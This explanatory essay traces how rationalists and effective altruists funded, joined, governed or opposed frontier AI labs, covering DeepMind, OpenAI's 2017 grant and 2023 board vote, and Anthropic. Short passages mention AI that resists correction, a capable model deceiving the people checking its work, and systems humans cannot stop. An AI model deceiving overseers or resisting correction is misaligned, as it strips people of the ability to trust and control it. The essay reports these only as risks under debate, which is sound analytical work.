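# Rationalists, Effective Altruists and the Question of Working with Frontier AI Labs

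## Two communities and the question between them

The rationalist community and effective altruism (EA) are two overlapping movements that took shape on blogs and around universities in the 2000s and early 2010s. Rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many people in both movements became convinced that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction, years before most of the public had heard the idea. Some of them went on to fund or work for frontier AI labs, and some now want those labs stopped. Frontier AI labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

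### The rationalists

The worry about AI is older than the rationalist community. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught American AI researcher, co-founded a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of essays on probability, bias and self-deception, which rationalists call the Sequences. They appeared first on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and then on LessWrong, which he launched in February 2009. Their main tool is Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift the probability one gives to a claim.

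The team that runs LessWrong traces the site's interest in AI partly to Yudkowsky and partly to members who wanted to improve the world as much as possible and decided long ago that AI would matter enormously. The team says most of its members maintain the site because of AI.

In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality, a MIRI spin-off, began teaching workshops on reasoning. A year later a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten, which became one of the community's best-known outlets. Many rationalists live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so people who argue about the labs often know people who work in them. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research, but by 2024 its leaders had concluded that continued AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and they turned to policy and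 public campaigning.

### The effective altruists

Effective altruism began with concern about poverty. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can relieve extreme suffering with little sacrifice is obliged to do so, just as a passer-by must pull a drowning child from a pond even if it ruins a good suit. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who went on living like a student and gave away the rest could cure some 42,000 people over a career. In 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. The founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella body,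 came up with the term "effective altruism" while setting it up that year, according to the Centre's *Our history*.

The largest EA-aligned funder of work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve most per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which has operated independently since 2017 and took its current name in November 2025.

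Effective altruism, a movement known for malaria nets, came to AI by looking for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. Extinction is as large as a problem gets, particularly for longtermists, who treat improving the far future as a key moral priority, and in the early 2010s very few people worked on AI safety. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many more. In the first EA survey, that same year, respondents could choose several causes: 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk or existential risk. By 2022, 34.3% of EA funding went to longtermism and existential risk. 80,000 Hours has since made AI its focus. Many effective altruists have stayed with global health or farm animals and have no particular stake in the argument over AI labs.

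Effective altruists' career advice also changed. Early on, they often recommended "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 the central organisations began to play this down, because billionaire donors had made money plentiful while people with the right skills were scarce. AI safety in particular needed technical experts more than money. Many of the jobs where such people could study advanced AI were at the labs, so hundreds of people had to consider whether it was ethical to take one.

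### How far they overlap

The two movements share many people, and editors at the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describe the overlap as large and continuing. When the first EA Summit met in the Bay Area in 2013, staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality attended alongside staff from GiveWell and 80,000 Hours. The keynote speakers included Karnofsky, Singer, and two technology investors who had funded rationalist causes, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Effective altruists also gave money to MIRI, which ranked fourth among charities in the 2014 EA survey, behind three that GiveWell recommended.

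Some of the same people post on both forums. Scott Alexander has an EA Forum account with more than fifty comments, and in December 2025 Yudkowsky posted there asking readers to contradict his account of what Open Philanthropy used to believe about AI. Neither community has a membership roll or an official line on the labs, so people who describe "what rationalists think" are usually giving their impression of their friends and the posts they read.

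### The shared fear

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Alignment work and capabilities work can be hard to separate, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

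Together, these give the basic argument. The leading labs aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. If they succeed before anyone has solved alignment, the resulting systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and people may be unable to stop them. Humans would then have about as much control over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

People on opposite sides of the argument about labs accept some version of this. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going extremely badly, a broader category than extinction, at 25%. MIRI's leaders think extinction is the default result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

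Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has described how strange this looks from a short distance away. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin separates people who expect AI to be a technological revolution on the scale of industrialisation from people who think superintelligence may be less than three years from being able to destroy the world. Anyone in the second group, Buterin writes, will naturally be appalled that others who sincerely hold the same belief are building the thing at full speed. (He claims only "medium confidence" in any of his own views about AI, and thinks more than that would be crazy.)

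The usual defence of working with a lab rests on counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a lab has two equally good candidates for an engineering job, one of whom worries about extinction. If the worried one declines, the lab hires the other, and the research goes ahead on the same schedule. So the worried engineer doesn't speed up the research by taking the job, and might push the lab towards caution. The same reasoning applies to a donor or a founder.

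The calculation only works if the replacement exists. An early, unusually generous donor or a researcher with a rare idea may have no substitute. The calculation also leaves out the effect on everyone else, such as outsiders who might be reassured by seeing safety people on the staff. Some critics doubt that it settles the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who says he is no deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties more than by results), still finds it close to evil in deontological terms to help build something that might kill everyone. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on.

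### From halting AI to building it

MIRI wants an internationally enforced global halt to the development of more powerful AI, arguing that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A stop could also begin with one company. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) sketches a lab that stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. Defining the pause in terms of the lab's own teams is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving finds it awkward that the company has to promise in advance to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, since companies seldom act on such evidence.

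Others put their effort into politicians and voters. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI describes how the group reaches the public through advertisements and legislators through cold emails, then explains the danger in plain terms. In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 came out in support of its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Some advisers had urged the group to stick to current issues, and Alfour takes the result as proof that they were wrong. The numbers are good evidence for him on that narrow point, since legislators were willing to put their names to a warning about extinction, but doing so is a much smaller commitment than voting for a costly law.

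Safety work inside the labs has a different rationale. Jan Leike, who has done alignment research at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn, is a prominent example. The argument for it is that alignment researchers need access to the strongest models, and that a company is more likely to listen to researchers it employs. Alexander, in a comment on the EA Forum, describes persuading AI companies as almost mundane, since they already have alignment teams and presumably hold budget meetings where outside arguments could influence how much those teams get. In the same exchange, he prefers to ask how much progress 10,000 copies of GPT-6 could make on alignment in a subjective century, rather than whether the problem is "easy" or "hard". A subjective century is the time it would take them to do what feels to them like a hundred years of thinking. Someone who expects the copies to make a lot of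 progress has good reason to want careful people at the labs when they become available, while someone who doesn't will see little use in safety work there.

Amodei's answer goes furthest. He and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself. The company reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded developers should be among the leaders, where they can study the strongest systems and push rivals to raise their standards. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers a riskier plan from the company's behaviour. Under this plan, Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead over competitors for alignment work, then build superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step meant to end the danger. CA23 thinks this plan is deeply flawed and expects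 Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. But CA23 also concedes that commercial success does bring influence over policy, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that few other plans for surviving superintelligence have been laid out from start to finish.

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark sorted everyone in AI safety into two camps, those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong reply by a self-described pessimist about alignment, objected that this would harden a tribal split. It instead distinguished two plans, which one person can support together: get governments to stop the race, or make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race cannot be stopped. The writer believed that far more money was going to the second plan, and concluded that the next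 dollar would do more good on the first, even for a donor who thought it less likely to succeed. The post gives no funding figures, though its conclusion depends on them. Its argument uses the EA test of neglectedness to support funding efforts to stop the race.

### Where the line runs

Roughly speaking, MIRI represents the rationalists and favors a halt, while Open Philanthropy represents the effective altruists and favors engagement, but many individuals in the two communities don't fit this division.

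Alexander, one of the most central rationalists, defends keeping safety-minded people in the labs but also wants a pause. In a reply to Buterin, which Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He opposes a view he labels SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which holds that such companies, their staff and their countries must stop regardless of what anyone else does. By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes that SURA has become the consensus in both rationalist and EA spaces, which would put him in the minority in both.

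Holly Elmore is an example in the opposite direction. She came up through effective altruism and went on to lead PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to frontier AI development. She was posting on the EA Forum by 2019, and her byline there shows a pause symbol next to the orange diamond that marks a Giving What We Can pledge.

MIRI's manner towards the labs has also changed. In 2022 OpenAI published its alignment plan, which was roughly to use AI systems that are not fully aligned to help align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the approach was wrong, but their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger posted on the EA Forum to pass on their "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish the plan, and to challenge Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own.

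## DeepMind, OpenAI and the first safety money, 2010 to 2023

People who feared superintelligence were among the first to help the companies that set out to build it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and the start-up found its first big investor through people connected to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board.

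### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 it was hard to interest investors in a company that aimed to build human-level AI. One who might listen was Peter Thiel, a technology investor and a donor to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. DeepMind's founders reached him through the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky helped introduce them, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

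Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about chess and the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are nominally worth the same. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. It was the first significant investment in DeepMind and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley.

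Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came to DeepMind by a similar route. He doubted the arguments about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Semafor describes him as an early backer of DeepMind and a member of its board. Tallinn has since corrected a forum post that made him sound like one of the company's main founding investors, saying that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%. According to Semafor's headline, he thinks he failed.

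According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Thiel liked the company partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind therefore probably had few substitutes for Thiel in 2010 but many by 2014, when Google bought it for more than $500 million. That makes the introduction to him one of the better candidates for help that made a difference. But a founder who prepares for a year to pitch one investor would presumably have pitched others, and nobody can show that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel.

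### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed some people who had accepted the argument about superintelligence. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of emails from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

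In June 2015 Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a five-person board should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. He suggested Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, as one of the five. In November Altman planned bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December, and its founders announced $1 billion in commitments. Musk had pressed for that figure and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

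Musk's private emails from the following February show how much he saw OpenAI as a contest with DeepMind. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also wrote that OpenAI would be beaten unless it hired the best people.

The Spectator notes that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In a later recollection, recorded on the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI came out of a conference on how to prevent an AI disaster and was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the founders feared that a secretive elite would get hold of AI, but the danger was that nobody knew how to build it properly, and making everything open and faster only worsened that. By 2021 he was writing that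 OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

Scott Alexander (2015) argued at length against openness in *Should AI Be Open?*, published six days after OpenAI's launch. An interviewer had asked the founders what would happen if Dr. Evil used their AI, and Altman had replied that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought the question assumed away the problem, because it took for granted that somebody could use a superintelligence at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch the machine on.

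Alexander stated the two assumptions behind his argument. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal-level to superhuman ability so fast that nobody has time to respond. The other is that a powerful AI is hard to control and may resist correction. He allowed that if AI improves slowly and stays manageable, openness has a real benefit, because no single owner can dominate everyone else, but he didn't think that benefit came close to justifying the risk. He also noticed that several of OpenAI's backers had read Nick Bostrom and were worried about AI themselves, so the project looked to him like an act of desperation by people who had given up on cooperation.

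The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks, when a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016 and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

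Altman had publicly promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but three weeks after the launch the founders privately conceded much of Alexander's point. Their concession addressed the danger of giving plans to Dr. Amoral, but not that of adding another competitor to the race.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in unusual detail why it was funding OpenAI. It would give $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

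OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. It wanted to be close to a company that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Its technical advisers thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. Open Philanthropy reasoned that such a company would influence whether people could do good safety research, whether other researchers respected that work, and what happened to policy if powerful AI looked imminent. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

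Open Philanthropy justified so large a sum partly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. It judged that OpenAI would then quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up very well. Open Philanthropy also knew about the argument over openness. It listed Alexander's essay among its sources and had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but OpenAI's more recent statements reassured it.

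The disclosures at the bottom of the page have attracted as much comment as the reasoning. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this fully and promptly, which counts in its favour. Still, it had relied on its technical advisers to decide which labs mattered most, and two of them worked at the lab it chose. It did not say whether it had set their views aside.

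### "The thing most likely to make that exact problem worse"

In spring 2017, Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, attacked the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If the research did lead to advanced AI, DeepMind's comfortable lead would have given it time to stop and check its work. A credible competitor would take that time away, even if it meant well. Each team trusts itself more than its rival, so each has a reason to skip safety steps if it thinks the other is about to finish. Publishing research also encourages more teams to join.

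Now suppose the research did not lead to superintelligence, which Hoffman considered more likely at the time. Then OpenAI was soaking up money, attention and talented recruits that could have gone to groups working directly on long-run alignment, such as MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The grant was bigger, he noted, than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations put together. (Later that year Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth of what OpenAI got.)

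Hoffman did not accuse anyone at OpenAI of bad faith. He praised Christiano's work and thought many of the staff sincerely wanted to prevent disaster. But he was puzzled that many people he talked to in the AI risk community would try to construct the best case for OpenAI's original plan, yet none of them would say they believed it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was in the same circles when OpenAI was forming similarly remembers that the most careful thinkers were mostly against the idea, but also thinks OpenAI would have become irrelevant next to DeepMind without far more computing power.

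At the time, the fear of a race could seem exaggerated. One person who had worked at a machine-learning start-up replied to Hoffman that existing models struggled with simple language tasks, and that nobody there could see how solving those would suddenly produce a superintelligence. The person added that researchers would probably be much more careful when things got closer. OpenAI's later language models made that reply outdated, along with Hoffman's own guess that the research was probably a sideshow. His other scenario, in which a credible rival makes everyone hurry, has proved much more accurate.

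In a follow-up, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman asked what OpenAI was getting out of the deal. He reasoned that if the money made no great difference to OpenAI, the company must have wanted something else, most obviously endorsement. The largest funder of AI safety would now be a material supporter of OpenAI and would find it awkward to denounce the company.

### Four votes in November 2023

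Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI listed the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. Karnofsky, the funder's representative, held one of the four votes and was the only director who had not helped found the company. The board later grew, and he was still on it in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic.

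Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year with Karnofsky's endorsement. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018, also had ties to effective altruism, as a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. By November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question site Quora, held four of the board's six seats. On the 17th, they dismissed Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

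The directors gave almost no further explanation to staff, investors or the public. Even Emmett Shear, whom they had brought in as interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign unless they told him their reasons. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days after his removal, under pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats, according to the publisher's description on Goodreads of Keach Hagey's Altman biography, *The Optimist*. Toner and McCauley were among them.

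The people involved have since given fuller accounts, mostly about honesty. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, mostly from material supplied by Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the episode was a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

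A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also judged that his conduct did not require his removal, a finding in which the new board had an obvious interest. Toner's complaint was that directors cannot oversee safety, or anything else, if the chief executive misleads them. Her account also doesn't support the popular story that effective altruists sacked Altman to stop a dangerous machine. The month she gave this account, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

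### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the grant by asking whether OpenAI was still a leading lab and whether the two organisations still agreed about risk. OpenAI did remain a leading lab, to a degree the funder could not have counted on in 2017. But the departure of much of OpenAI's safety staff in 2021, some of them to found Anthropic, and the events of November 2023 suggest that by then little agreement about risk remained.

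The most important question is whether Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board changed what the company did, and outsiders can't answer it. Asked about this on the EA Forum, Moskovitz was unsure what he could share for legal reasons. He described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them, but added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Another user gave a secondhand account, recalling that Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, had mentioned positive changes from the seat that she was not free to describe. The public evidence is thin partly because, according to a researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, people with inside experience and a bad impression feel both constrained and conflicted about speaking.

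The clearest documented result of the seat is the November 2023 vote to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Removal required four votes on the six-member board, and exactly four directors voted for it, including the one Karnofsky had endorsed when he left. In that sense the grant bought what a board seat is supposed to provide. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without him because its staff and investors wanted him back.

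Critics disagree about what went wrong. One LessWrong commenter thinks losing the seat destroyed the value of the deal, and was surprised that the safety community fought so little for one of its most important assets. An EA Forum user objected that effective altruists gave Altman money and credibility without strong reason to trust him, mostly refrained from criticising him, and then fired him without warning. On the second view, fighting harder for the seat would have repeated the same mistake.

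Another claim is that the grant sped OpenAI up. OpenAI already existed, so the grant can't have created it, and Moskovitz sees an "effectively 0%" chance that the company would not have started up without it. After going back over the correspondence, he thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and adopted a for-profit structure earlier, or its original donors would have given more. He hopes that taking part slowed things down, though as the donor he has every reason to hope so. OpenAI's own timeline fits his account fairly well. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than the $30 million grant, and by that summer they had agreed with Musk on a for-profit.

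A forum user who disagreed with Moskovitz offered a toy model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million, and one ball in a hundred is a result impressive enough to bring in a giant investor. Thirty draws would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of success, but would add practically nothing to the chances of a lab that already had $1 billion. Moskovitz called the analogy bad because, in his experience, investors get excited by a good story and modest milestones. He also pointed out that OpenAI could in theory draw on up to $1 billion that its founders had pledged.

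Much of that pledge never arrived. OpenAI says its nonprofit received a little over $130 million in donations in total, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter. Musk, who had promised to cover any shortfall, left the board less than a year after the grant. With $100 million of other money in the toy model, the extra $30 million raises the chance of a winning ball from about 63% to about 73%. The model's 1% is invented, so the result is only as good as that guess, but it shows why both sides can be reasonable. The grant was too small to account for OpenAI's success, but too large a share of its early budget for anyone to be confident that it made no difference. Its effect also depends on whether another donor would have filled the gap. Moskovitz claims one would have, and he was well placed to judge people's intentions in 2017, but nobody can now test that judgement.

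The endorsement was harder to replace than the money, since no other donor could have supplied the approval of the largest funder in AI safety. Hoffman's argument is therefore stronger on this point. But Amodei and Christiano were already working at OpenAI when the grant was announced, so OpenAI could attract prominent safety researchers without it.

Karnofsky has defended the purpose of the grant more than its results. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that part of the aim had been to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development", and he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, raised a wider worry. He cited a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of effective altruism's biggest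 effects, through its concern about AI, had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Berger presented this as a way well-meant warnings could have done harm, without saying that Nielsen was right, and said he had not seen effective altruists grapple with it much. Effective altruists were still arguing about it with MIRI in 2026.

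## Anthropic and its ties to effective altruism

In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of researchers and managers left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a company that would put safety first. Effective altruists supplied most of its early money, many of its staff and most of the outsiders who first oversaw it. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so effective altruists now have to judge a company that has made some of them extremely rich.

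### Why they left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research. He left with his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy there, and several colleagues who had worked on its language models. Anthropic has seven co-founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Anthropic's founders had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. Many accounts blame the $1 billion that OpenAI took from Microsoft in 2019, but Dario Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with a different one should leave with colleagues they trust and try it out. On a 2022 podcast, Dario and Daniela Amodei recalled that the founders met masked in backyards during the pandemic. They described the company as a "focused research bet" on AI systems that are helpful, honest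 and harmless.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory the "race to the top". He assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, and he gives three reasons for careful people to be among the leaders.

One argument for building frontier models is that safety researchers need to study them, because some failures only appear in very capable models. For instance, a model can't deceive the people checking its work until it is capable enough to predict what they will check. Training such models costs billions of dollars, so the researchers also need investors and a product to sell.

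A lab can also influence its rivals. If it adopts a safeguard and still makes money, competitors can no longer say the safeguard is unaffordable, and their customers and recruits start asking why those companies lack it. Amodei has said he is glad when competitors copy Anthropic, even though Anthropic loses what set it apart, because it then has to find the next improvement.

Finally, legislators listen to the companies that build the best models. When one of them asks for regulation, the others have a harder time arguing that rules would destroy the industry.

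Each of these reasons is plausible, but if a lab's influence depends on being at the frontier, it loses that influence when a safety measure makes it fall behind. The theory therefore works best for visible safeguards that take few resources, and worst for slowing down, the measure MIRI cares about most. It also leaves open Hoffman's objection to OpenAI, that a credible competitor takes away whatever time a leader might have used to be careful.

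Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists among his main takeaways from the company's share filing that it won't slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

### Money and people

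Anthropic raised $124 million in its first investment round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an earlier investor in DeepMind, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the most famous donor in effective altruism, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. FTX put in about $500 million, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion.

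Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, but Anthropic's early backers made investments, so they would profit if the lab did well. Their money was probably also harder to replace than the OpenAI grant. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic from 2023, after ChatGPT had made the field fashionable, but in 2021 and early 2022 a new lab with a safety mission and no product had far fewer potential funders.

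Some people with a chance to invest in Anthropic had reservations. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that founding another lab was also a form of proliferation. One rationalist who turned down an early chance to buy shares later said they did so mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, and partly for fear of becoming biased in the company's favour.

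The personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism are older than the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells Kaplan's story of a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed how to find out which charities do the most good. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th signatory.

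Effective altruists also had a role in governing Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. In early 2025 the trustees were Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had long received GiveWell money. Paul Christiano was a former trustee.

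It is less clear how much power the trustees have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as independent and financially disinterested, and confirms their right to choose most of the board. But the founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

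Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Others from Open Philanthropy followed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes nearly seven years at the funder, where he came to lead the team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

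### "A bit of an outdated term"

Two months after Karnofsky's move, Wired published a profile of Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the label and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

Effective altruists quickly listed the pledges, the trustees, the investors and Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky. The main complaint, made on the movement's own forum, was that denying these ties was both dishonest and pointless, since anyone could check them in minutes. The writer did not object to the Amodeis rejecting the label, but argued that leaders who were evasive about something so small were harder to trust about something large. Another person found a 2017 wedding page on which the couple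 said they were both excited about effective altruism. Some readers thought it was unfair to quote it.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the two quotations were misleading. The employee called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee also pointed out that a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by searching for their most damning remarks, and that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

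Anthropic had an obvious motive for keeping its distance. Bankman-Fried had badly damaged the movement's name, and by 2026 it also had enemies in Washington. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) covers the administration's attacks on effective altruists for promoting AI "doom". According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a White House memo accused them of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and Dario Amodei, a key figure in the movement's early days, now distances himself from it. This hostility explains the evasiveness but doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that wants politicians to believe its warnings has a lot to lose if it is caught being evasive about something so easy to check.

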